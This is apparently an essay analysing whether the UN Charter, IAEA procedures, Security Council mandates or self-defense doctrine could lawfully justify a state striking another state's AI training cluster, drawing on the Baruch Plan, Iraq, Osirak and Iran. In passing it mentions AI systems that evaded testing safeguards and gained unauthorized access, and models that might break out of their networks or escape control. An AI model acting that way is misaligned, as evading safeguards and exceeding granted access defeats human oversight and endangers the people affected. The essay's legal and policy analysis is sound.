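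If a proposal for an AI inspection agency contains no clause on force, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force applies in full. Joining the agency and helping it catch state B cheating would give state A no new right to bomb B's cluster. A would need a legal basis outside the agency's treaty, such as authorization from the Security Council, to which the IAEA reports noncompliance.

### How the IAEA handles a violation

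Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that founded the agency, lays down what happens when inspectors find a violation:

1. The inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states.
2. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it immediately.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
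4. If the state does not take full corrective action within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.
5. The agency may also suspend the state's rights of membership. This takes a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, in which all members sit, and it applies only to persistent violators.

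None of the steps involves force. Article III requires the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence and to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

The penalties were also designed for an agency that has given the state something it can take back. The IAEA's founders in 1956 expected it to store nuclear material and hand it out for peaceful projects. The company in B bought its 10,000 chips from a manufacturer, so an AI agency could not recall them. Suspension would hurt B more if the AI agency controlled the supply of new chips, but B could finish the current run without them.

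The IAEA's recent handling of Iran shows how long the procedure can take. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors account for its nuclear material. In a later resolution, the IAEA (2026) Board described Iran's failures as non-compliance "in the context of Article XII.C" and regretted that Iran had not remedied them in the previous 12 months. According to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, reporting Iran to the Council took a separate resolution, which the Board adopted by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) dates the vote to 9 September 2026 and notes that the Board explicitly backed a diplomatic settlement.

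Nearly fifteen months had passed since the finding. Israel had begun bombing Iran the day after it, claiming self-defense. B's cluster could pass the draft treaty's training limit in a day or two. An AI agency could certainly work faster than the IAEA, but fifteen months would be too slow even for the training runs that worry people most, which take weeks or months.

Russia, China and Niger voted against reporting Iran but were outvoted. The Board decides most questions by simple majority and no member has a veto, so an AI agency with the same rules could reach a finding about B over the objections of B's most powerful friends. That would be useful to A, because governments would be more likely to believe inspectors than A's intelligence services. But the report would then go to the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

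The Council may also take no action on a report. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea in 1993, and the Council asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions. When the Board reported Syria in 2011 for secretly building a reactor, the Council did nothing. The Council has never authorized force because of an IAEA finding.

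The IAEA's members have condemned attacks on nuclear sites. In 1985 its General Conference resolved that any armed attack on, or threat against, a nuclear facility devoted to peaceful purposes violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. In 1990 it added that an attack on a facility under safeguards would require the Security Council to act immediately. These resolutions do not bind states, and an attacker can dispute whether a facility is "devoted to peaceful purposes". They still count against citing the IAEA as a model for destroying data centers, because an AI agency that followed its example would more likely condemn A's strike than order it.

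### The Baruch Plan

The United States had once wanted a much stronger agency. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a new body of the Security Council's members and Canada. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, license the rest and inspect everything. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

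The earlier American report on which Baruch based his plan had relied mainly on other states learning that a state had seized the authority's plants in time to respond. Baruch thought this inadequate and also demanded immediate and certain penalties for violators. Since a permanent member could block such penalties in the Security Council, he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

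The Soviet Union rejected the plan and any weakening of the veto. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons first and work out controls later. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet and expected the other Council members to side with the United States, so it had good reason to fear a rule that let a majority punish it. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement. The IAEA's founders left the veto unchanged ten years later.

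Baruch correctly saw that if an inspectorate depends on the Security Council, a permanent member can break the rules and then veto the penalty. His solution required every permanent member to give up that veto in advance, and the state that was behind in the technology had the least reason to agree. China might similarly object today to a plan that American officials drafted, or the United States to one that left it outnumbered.

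### The steps to a Council mandate

The Security Council can act without waiting for an inspectorate, but it must make a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter before it can impose measures on a state. If the state running the AI project has not attacked anyone, a state seeking authorization to strike would have to persuade the Council that the project is a threat to the peace.

After such a finding, the Council has several options short of force. Under Article 40, it can call on B to comply with provisional measures, which do not prejudge anyone's rights. A pause in training would suit this article well because the company would keep its chips and half-trained model, B would admit nothing, and inspectors would have time to investigate. In July 2006, the Council used Article 40 to demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, an activity that several other states carry out lawfully.

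The Council could use sanctions under Article 41 to order all UN members to stop selling chips to B and to cut the data center off from foreign networks. After North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council expressly limited its measures to those under Article 41 so that no government could read the resolution as permitting force.

The Security Council can authorize force under Article 42 of the UN Charter. It need not try sanctions first if it expects them to fail, which would matter if B's training run had only a few days left. The Charter's drafters expected states to make troops available to the Council under special agreements, but no state ever concluded one, so the Council relies on willing states to provide forces.

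Security Council mandates are often broad, but Resolution 221 (1966) was very narrow. The white minority government of Southern Rhodesia had declared independence from Britain in 1965, and by the following April oil tankers were heading for the port of Beira, in Mozambique, with fuel for it. The Council found a threat to the peace and called on Britain to stop ships that it reasonably believed to be carrying the oil, by force if necessary. The mandate covered one state's navy, one port and one cargo, and the tankers were private property. Stopping a ship at sea is much less intrusive than bombing a building in another country, but Resolution 221 is still a reasonable model for a mandate with a single target.

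A resolution aimed at B's cluster would probably contain:

- a finding that the training run, or B's refusal to stop it, is a threat to the peace;
- a statement that the Council is acting under Chapter VII of the Charter;
- a demand that B shut down the cluster by a certain date;
- permission for A, or for any member state, to use "all necessary means" to disable the cluster if B misses that date;
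- a duty to report back, and a date on which the permission ends.

State A's lawyers would first check whether the Security Council had authorized force. If it had only condemned State B's conduct, the ban on force would still apply.

### Whether a training run threatens the peace

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Security Council has applied the term to many situations other than military threats between states. In 1992 it applied the term to Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and respond to demands over the Lockerbie airliner bombing, and later that year to the human suffering caused by Somalia's civil war. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held in 1995 that a threat to the peace is largely a political concept, but that the Council must stay within the Charter's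 purposes and principles.

Weapons programs are the closest comparison for AI. In January 1992 the Council's members declared that the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to international peace and security. Resolution 1540 of 2004 then required all states to keep such weapons from terrorists, including states that had never joined the relevant treaties. Neither action required an armed attack or evidence that one was imminent. The main advantage of the Council's authority over a claim of self-defense is that the Council can deal with a danger that may be years away.

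A could argue that a superintelligence in B would endanger people everywhere, much as a virus or a stolen warhead would. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that it faced "an unprecedented threat" that ignored borders and that no member could contain alone, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call pointed to AI systems that had already evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

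B would reply that Chinese and American companies have already trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If a run of that size threatens the peace in B, it would seem to do so in California too. A's best answer is that the danger lies in B's refusal to admit inspectors, not in the amount of computation. The Council's 2006 demand on Iran supports this answer. Inspectors had been unable to verify the purpose of an activity in Iran, and the Council told Iran to stop it while accepting the same activity in other states.

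B could also accept that the project is a threat but deny that it justifies force. The Council responded to Ebola by calling for aid and to Libya's conduct with sanctions. It authorized force in Somalia, but people were already dying there and the troops were to protect relief supplies. It has never authorized an attack on a laboratory or factory solely because of what the site might one day produce.

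The Security Council has repeatedly debated AI under the heading "maintenance of international peace and security", for instance in September 2025 (*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, United Nations, 2025), but putting an item on the agenda is not a finding under Article 39, and the debates do not yet amount to one. Some members do not want the Council to treat AI mainly as a security matter. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council, describes some members' preference for the General Assembly and specialized forums, and Russia's concern about pre-empting talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

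Many members showed the same reluctance a year later, saying in September 2026 that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN bodies, according to IPS Journal's opinion article *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a statement on AI from four countries that encourages cooperation in assessing risks and avoids forcing early decisions on disputed issues. Governments that hesitate to treat AI as the Council's business are far from authorizing missile strikes on data centers.

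The law would probably not prevent the Council from acting. No court routinely reviews its findings, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request for emergency protection against the consequences of one. If enough members agreed that B's project threatened the peace, their finding would very likely stand. Members would agree more readily if inspectors had reported that the unfinished model could, for example, design a pathogen or break out of its network, and B had then expelled the inspectors. Evidence that the company had exceeded a numerical threshold in a treaty would be much less persuasive.

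### The Iraq resolutions

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Security Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed sanctions four days later, which shows that it can move quickly when its members agree. Resolution 678, adopted on 29 November, gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. If Iraq did not, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce the Council's demand for withdrawal and later relevant resolutions, and to restore peace and security in the area. That phrase was widely understood to authorize force. Twelve members voted in favor, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained, which does not count as a veto.

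Resolution 687 set the terms of the cease-fire in April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and material for nuclear weapons, under the supervision of the IAEA and a special UN commission. In 1996 the commission's inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, a factory that had produced biological weapons.

The disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is probably the nearest precedent for disabling another state's AI cluster without an airstrike. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept the removal or destruction of its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. The Council could give an AI agency a similar mandate to remove a noncompliant state's chips or destroy them on site. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions when it agreed, and it still obstructed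 the inspectors for years.

In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it "a final opportunity to comply" under tougher inspections and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 without a further resolution. They argued that the old permission had come back to life:

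1. The Council had authorized force in Resolution 678 and had never withdrawn the permission.
2. The cease-fire in Resolution 687 suspended the permission on condition that Iraq disarmed.
3. A material breach of that condition ended the suspension, and the Council had found one in Resolution 1441.
4. If Iraq committed further violations, Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and consider them, but did not require it to vote again.

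Critics answered that the Council had authorized force in 1990 to free Kuwait, which had been free for twelve years. They argued that in Resolution 687 the Council had declared a formal cease-fire and reserved for itself the decision on "such further steps as may be required", so individual governments could not decide that the permission had revived. The Council's members also knew that "all necessary means" was the wording that authorized force, but in 2002 they had chosen "serious consequences" instead. When they voted, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured them that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". But he added that the text would not stop a state from enforcing the Council's resolutions if the Council failed to act.

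Britain's chief legal adviser, the Attorney General Lord Goldsmith, had doubts. On 7 March 2003 he told the prime minister that a "reasonable case" could be made for revival but that a further resolution would be the safest course. Britain, the United States and Spain had proposed one, but abandoned it on 17 March for lack of support. Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, later called the invasion illegal, and a Dutch government inquiry concluded in 2010 that it had lacked an adequate mandate. Most international lawyers have also agreed with these criticisms.

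A might face the same temptation. Suppose the Council authorizes A to disable B's cluster, and B shuts the cluster down the day before the deadline. Four years later, the company starts another forbidden run in a new building. A could claim that B's breach has revived the old authorization, but the claim would be weak, especially if the original resolution named the site or had an expiry date. It would be weaker still if the Council had only found B in breach of the AI treaty and warned of serious consequences.

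The inspectors in Iraq were also better informed than the governments that overrode them. On 7 March 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program, and the invaders later found none either. This is a good argument for an AI inspectorate, even one that cannot authorize anything. If A is wrong about what B's cluster is doing, inspectors may discover the mistake before A strikes.

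### The veto

A Security Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes to recommend a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but it may vote on decisions under Chapter VII, which any permanent member can veto. China or the United States could therefore veto a finding that its own data center threatens the peace.

Security Council authorization is unworkable for the projects that matter most. American and Chinese companies lead the field, so the two states most likely to host the first superintelligence can each veto any resolution against it. If the state hosting a cluster is a permanent member, another state cannot get a mandate to strike it unless the host government wants the cluster destroyed, in which case the host could simply consent to the strike.

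The permanent members also disagree about whether the world needs an AI regulator. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that at the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to share best practices. China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, and France asked for an international framework. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

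Permanent members use their vetoes to protect allies as well as themselves. In May 2022 thirteen members of the Council voted for new sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests, but Russia and China vetoed them. An earlier commitment by the Council to act does not prevent such a veto. In September 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the Council unanimously decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its commitment to give up chemical weapons. When a UN investigation later blamed Syrian forces for further attacks, Russia and China vetoed the sanctions. A's government should expect a veto if B is close to a permanent member, or if the company that owns the cluster is a subsidiary of an American or Chinese one.

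A has a realistic chance of winning Council authorization only if B has no such protector. Whether B is a party to the AI treaty makes little difference to the Council's power over it, though a broken promise would help A win votes. The five permanent members might well agree to stop a superintelligence project in a small, isolated country, because it would threaten all of them. The Times of Israel also reports that the United States and China have at least discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. But force would be hardest to justify as necessary in the cases where the Council was most likely to authorize it. A small country would almost certainly depend on imported chips, and a Council united enough to authorize missiles could first cut off its spare parts, money and network connections.

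Supporters of an AI agency could try to deal with the veto in advance, as Baruch did. Abolishing it would require a Charter amendment, which every permanent member would have to ratify. The permanent members could instead promise, in the AI treaty, not to veto measures against a state that the agency had found in violation. If China, for example, broke this promise, it would violate the treaty, but its veto would probably still count, because the Charter governs voting in the Council and takes priority over other treaties.

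Conditional authorization would be more promising. Resolution 678 authorized force against Iraq only if it missed a deadline, and the Council could similarly permit force against any undeclared cluster that the agency certified as training above a stated level. The permanent members would vote once, before anyone knew whose cluster would be targeted, and none of them could veto the later strike. Ending the permission would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so the original resolution would need an expiry date.

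This design is legally plausible, though many lawyers think the Council must keep overall control of the force it authorizes and so could not leave everything to the agency. The political obstacle is that the United States and China would have to expose their own data centers to attack. They would more likely exempt themselves, so the authorization would not cover the states with the largest clusters.

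### Majorities outside the Council

After a veto, A might turn to the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote. The Assembly may discuss almost any question of peace and security, but under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter it can generally only make recommendations. Article 11(2) requires it to refer any question that needs "action" to the Security Council. In a 1962 advisory opinion on the cost of UN peacekeeping, the International Court of Justice held that "action" here means coercive or enforcement action, which only the Council can order.

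A's lawyers would point to the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which the Assembly adopted in November 1950 after the Soviet veto had blocked the Council from acting on the Korean War. It lets the Assembly meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures if a lack of unanimity among the permanent members keeps the Council from doing its job. Under the resolution, the Assembly can recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. B's training run is at most a threat to the peace, so the Assembly could not use the resolution to recommend bombing B.

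The limitation may not matter, because a General Assembly recommendation cannot lift the ban on force. If state B had invaded state A, other states would already have a right to help A defend itself, and the Assembly could urge them to use it. Most lawyers think the Assembly cannot create such a right where none exists. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a similar demand in the Security Council, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. The vote isolated Russia but gave other states no new legal powers.

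The Assembly could still help A by condemning B, recommending sanctions, setting up an investigation of the cluster or asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. It has already created a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. An authoritative report from such a body might persuade B's government to stop the run, which would be much safer than a strike.

A majority vote of the AI agency's own council would be an even weaker legal basis for a strike. The Security Council can authorize force because nearly every state has accepted the UN Charter, but the agency's founding states could not give it a power over non-parties that none of them had.

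Article 53 of the UN Charter bars regional bodies such as the African Union from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. An AI agency with members on every continent would not be a regional body, but it would be odd if the Charter left it freer to use force than a regional one.

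## Self-defense against an AI project

If B is a permanent member of the Security Council, or has one as a protector, A can expect no mandate to strike. Self-defense is the only exception to the ban on force that A could invoke without anybody else's permission. The drafters of Article XII rely on it, and most threats under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need it to be lawful. Neither group sets out the argument in full, but it would have to run roughly like this:

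1. A superintelligence built anywhere would threaten the survival of every state.
2. Building one is therefore an armed attack on other states, or the start of one.
3. No defense will work once the system exists, so the last chance to stop it comes before any attack.
4. A strike on the cluster is necessary, because nothing milder would stop the work in time.
5. The strike is proportionate, because one building is a small loss beside the survival of a state.

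The first premise is a prediction about technology, which lawyers cannot settle. Even if it is true, A would still bear the burden of proving an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice placed that burden on the United States in the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, in which the United States pleaded self-defense for destroying Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf.

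### Accidents and bids for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that A will fear both that the company in B will lose control of its system and that B will keep control and use it to overpower A. A loss of control would resemble an industrial accident. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, fallout drifted across much of Europe. Governments complained that the Soviet Union had warned them late, but none claimed that it had attacked them. A superintelligence might do far more damage, but the amount of damage does not turn an accident into an attack. The "scale and effects" test from the Nicaragua case separates grave uses of force from minor ones, so it applies only if somebody has used force.

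Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as a state's mainly when that state instructs, directs or controls it. Licensing the company or failing to regulate it is not enough. A state considering a strike could try to treat the company itself as the attacker. Since 2001, the United States and several other governments have claimed a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many states dispute this doctrine, and even its supporters apply it to groups that have attacked somebody or are about to, which does not describe a company that hopes to sell a useful product.

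Intention is a further obstacle. Buchan reports that most writers on the subject think a state breaks the ban on force only if it means to use force, and that those who go into detail usually require hostile intent toward the affected state. On that view, if B's intelligence service released an AI system only to spy on A, and the system unexpectedly wiped the data that A's power grid depends on, B would not have used force against A. Buchan disagrees, arguing that the ban rests on objective responsibility, so a state can break it without being at fault.

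A's lawyers would prefer Buchan's view, but it gives them limited support. His argument concerns the use of force under Article 2(4), and an armed attack under Article 51 may require more. In *Oil Platforms*, the judges counted against the United States the lack of proof that a mine which damaged one ship was laid with the specific intention of harming American vessels. Buchan's examples also involve AI systems that a state has deployed in an operation against or inside another country, whereas B's company is still training its system.

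A would also have to show causation. Buchan regards a case as beyond serious doubt when a state intends forcible effects and they occur "as a direct result of the State's conduct". Before the training run could lead to a death in A, the company would have to finish the model, the model would have to acquire dangerous abilities, the safeguards would have to fail, and the system would have to reach A and do harm there. Any of these steps might not happen. A can reasonably call the run reckless, but it is hard to call it the cause of an attack that depends on so much else.

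If B's government ordered the run in order to dominate A, most of these problems disappear, because the conduct belongs to the state and the state is hostile. But there is still no attack. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein defends "interceptive" self-defense, against an attack that has started but not yet done any damage. His best-known example is the Japanese fleet that sailed for Pearl Harbor in 1941, which he thinks the United States could lawfully have sunk on the way. Training a model is closer to building the fleet's aircraft carriers, which didn't give anyone a right to bomb Japan's shipyards. The Nicaragua judgment confirmed that a state may generally arm itself unless it has promised not to.

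B could also come to dominate A without violence, by using its system to design better products, run better companies and win over A's allies until A had no real choice but to follow B's wishes. That would be a disaster for A's independence, but it would not be armed force. It would also fall well short of the digital sabotage with widespread economic effects that a few governments, including Norway's, accept may count as force. Buchan considers even their position too broad.

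The two fears therefore support different premises. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it threatens every state, as the first premise requires, but B is also a victim and has attacked no one. If B can control it, a deliberate attack is conceivable, but the danger is to B's rivals and depends on what B decides. An argument that combines the universal danger of the first scenario with the hostile intention of the second does not describe either scenario.

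### How close an attack must be

Suppose nevertheless that B means to attack A once its system is ready. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, distinguishes imminent attacks from merely possible ones. Several scholars allow the victim to act first against an imminent attack, which is called anticipatory self-defense, though others still dispute this. A strike against a merely possible attack is preventive, and Roscini finds no basis for it in the text of Article 51 or the general practice of states.

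Supporters of anticipatory self-defense usually begin with the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and boarded the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been carrying supplies to the rebels. They set it on fire and sent it toward the falls, and at least one American died. In 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the act must be limited to what that need required.

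The *Caroline* is an awkward precedent for striking first, because the rebels had already begun fighting, so Britain was not acting against a purely future danger, and because the incident happened a century before the UN Charter. Some lawyers therefore reject anticipatory force altogether. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, holds that pre-emptive strikes without the Security Council's authorization always violate international law. But many governments and scholars have adopted Webster's words as the modern test. Roscini thinks that anyone who accepts this test must apply it very strictly, allowing force only when an attack is unavoidable and so near that there is no time to try anything else.

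A is unlikely to meet that standard. B's run will last at least weeks, and A needs days to plan its raid. A government that spends those days choosing between sanctions, sabotage and missiles has both a choice of means and time to deliberate.

A looser reading asks when the victim will lose its ability to defend itself, instead of when the attack will start. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the chief legal adviser at Britain's Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defense against armed groups. He listed five factors for judging imminence:

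- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the expected attack belongs to a pattern of continuing armed activity;
- its likely scale and the harm it would do;
- the likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively in self-defense with less harm to others.

The last of Bethlehem's factors is why lawyers speak of a "last window of opportunity". A group planning a bombing may surface once and then hide among civilians until the bomb goes off. If its intended victims have to wait until the attack is close, they may never be able to stop it. Britain and Australia publicly adopted Bethlehem's factors in 2017, so this reading has some official support.

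This reading is also the most favorable to A. The likely harm is extreme, and MAIM's case for acting early is that there will be no later opportunity. The other factors are against A. Nobody knows the probability of an attack, B has no record of armed activity against A, and the threat is immediate only if the system is nearly finished and B plans to use it. Bethlehem was writing about groups that had already killed people and intended to kill more. His factors help to decide whether an armed attack is imminent when its date is uncertain, but they assume that somebody is preparing one. The last chance in MAIM's argument is a chance to stop B from *having* a superintelligence, which is different from stopping an attack with it.

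### The doctrine of 2002 and the UN's answer

In September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States published a National Security Strategy that called for adapting the concept of an imminent threat to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. It also called for anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Waiting for a visible mobilization made sense when armies took weeks to assemble, but a hidden warhead gives no such notice. The legal scholar John Yoo, then an official in the Justice Department, defended a similar approach, in which a state weighs the probability of an attack and the magnitude of the harm as well as the time remaining.

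This is a serious argument, and it applies to AI at least as well as to warheads. Its weakness is that a large enough harm outweighs every other factor. Suppose A estimates a one-in-a-million chance that B's training run will kill all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, more than twice the number who died on 11 September 2001. Under a test of expected harm, A could bomb B to prevent a catastrophe that would almost certainly never have happened. A defender of the argument could set a minimum probability, say one in ten, but no treaty or custom supplies the figure, and A would still be the one estimating the probability.

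Few governments accepted the doctrine. Lord Goldsmith told Britain's prime minister in March 2003 that, in his opinion, international law did not recognize a broad right to pre-empt future dangers. When the United States invaded Iraq that month, it relied mainly on old Security Council resolutions in its letter to the Council, although it had published the doctrine only six months before.

The fullest reply came in December 2004 from the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of former ministers and officials whom Kofi Annan had asked to review the UN's security system. The panel accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It then considered dangers that are real but not imminent, such as a state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel wrote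 that a government with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, and that if the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment.

Supporters of a strike on B can fairly object to those two words. The panel assumed that a threat that is not imminent leaves time to try something else. That assumption might fail for a superintelligence, because the attack could be years away while the last chance to prevent it is next week. If B is China, the Council will also refuse to authorize a strike, whatever the evidence shows. But the panel had considered the risk of a mistaken refusal and thought the risk of letting each government decide for itself was worse: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Its report does not bind states, and the governments at the UN's World Summit in 2005 declined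 to endorse any new reading of Article 51. A dangerous gap in the law would be a reason to change the law, but A would need that change before it launched its aircraft.

### What crossing a compute limit proves

The justification for pre-emption under Article XII rests partly on speed, so the pace of B's cluster matters. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives the speed of one H100 chip as 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so this estimate assumes that B gets 40 percent of that speed. B's 10,000 chips then perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second (10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) and reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 253,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. The table gives the same calculation for other totals, and for 16 chips, the largest cluster that a party may keep without declaring it.

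| Total computation | 10,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (advance reporting begins) | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training of an existing model) | 7 hours | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for any training run) | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 292 days | 500 years |

If A complained the moment the run began, B's explanation could come two days too late, but the draft has a faster procedure. Once the agency calls for a challenge inspection, B must admit inspectors within 24 hours, when the run would be about a third of the way to the limit. If the Executive Council voted promptly, inspectors could enter the building before the run exceeded the limit. If A had not asked for this inspection, it could hardly claim that it had no alternative to missiles.

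The larger problem is that Webster's formula concerns the time until B attacks, whereas 2.9 days is the time until B breaks a rule. The limit is deliberately low, so passing it is very weak evidence that B is about to have a superintelligence.

Iran's nuclear program offers a comparison. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade. When Iran exceeded the cap in 2019, other governments called it a breach and argued about sanctions. They did not treat enrichment to 4.5 percent as an imminent attack, because a low limit is meant to reveal cheating while there is still time for other measures.

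The claim of urgency fails for a small cluster, because a party that hid 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit. Better training methods could make a run of that size more dangerous in the meantime, but they would not be evidence of B's intentions this week.

Evidence of an imminent attack would look quite different. Inspectors or spies might find that the finished system can disable A's air defenses, that B's generals have orders to use it, and that they have begun to probe A's military networks. The readings of Article 51 give roughly these answers as B moves in that direction:

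| What is happening in B | Attack must have begun | Attack must be imminent | "Last window" | 2002 doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company passes 10²⁴ FLOP | No right to strike | No right | No right | Arguable |
| The government orders a run to gain dominance | No right | No right | Doubtful | Right to strike |
| The system is finished, and the government plans to attack A at some later date | No right | No right | Arguable | Right to strike |
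| B's forces prepare to attack A within hours | No right | Right to strike, if nothing else would work | Right to strike | Right to strike |
| The attack has begun | Right to strike | Right to strike | Right to strike | Right to strike |

### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

No state has yet bombed a data center to stop a training run and then defended the bombing on legal grounds. The closest precedents are raids on nuclear sites, which matter here for the legal claims the attackers made and how other governments responded.

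Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq wanted a bomb to use against it, and that the reactor would soon start operating, after which a raid would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was a last-window argument, decades before the phrase became common, and it was fairly strong because the reactor's start-up set a physical deadline. Iraq had also fought Israel in several wars and had never signed an armistice with it.

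The Council rejected the argument unanimously. In Resolution 487, it strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The British delegate, echoing Webster, denied that there had been any instant or overwhelming need for self-defense. The American delegate, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave a narrower reason for her vote, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which leaves open what she would have said if it had. Even so, Osirak is a precedent against A, although Yudkowsky cites it as one in favor of bombing data centers.

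On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Hardly any government protested. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018 and sent the Security Council no claim of self-defense, while Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. Because governments were given no legal argument for the raid, their silence does not show that they accepted one, though some writers read it as a sign that attitudes had softened since Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. If one state secretly bombed another's AI data center and the target state kept quiet, the attacker might likewise escape condemnation without having shown that it had a right to strike.

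### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel did state a legal case when it attacked Iran in June 2025. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025), its UN ambassador, Danny Danon, and its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, told the Security Council that Iran's nuclear weapon and missile programs posed an "existential and imminent threat". They called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

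The wording is close to what A would write about B. The window in that sentence closes when Iran *acquires* the weapons, and any attack with them would come at some unknown later time. But Danon and Sa'ar also cited the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in April and October 2024, its support for armed groups around Israel, its plan to build 10,000 more missiles in three years, and a speech less than a month old in which its Supreme Leader had called Israel a cancerous tumor that "must be eradicated". They also wrote of an "ongoing armed conflict".

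The United States joined Israel's attack on Iran on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) claims collective self-defense of Israel and does not contain the word "imminent". It describes the Israeli attack of 13 June as the latest stage of an existing conflict, and says that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would not use a nuclear device. ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal* points out that a claim of collective self-defense is valid only if the ally itself has a right to self-defense, and that Israel's claim of an imminent attack was factually doubtful. The US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

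Several members of the Security Council condemned Israel's attack on the day it began, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). Iran answered the American letter in one of its own, which the United Nations (2025) circulated, arguing that Article 51 applies "only if an armed attack occurs". It also invoked Resolution 487 on Osirak, as The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports. (Iran had itself bombed Osirak in 1980, during its war with Iraq.)

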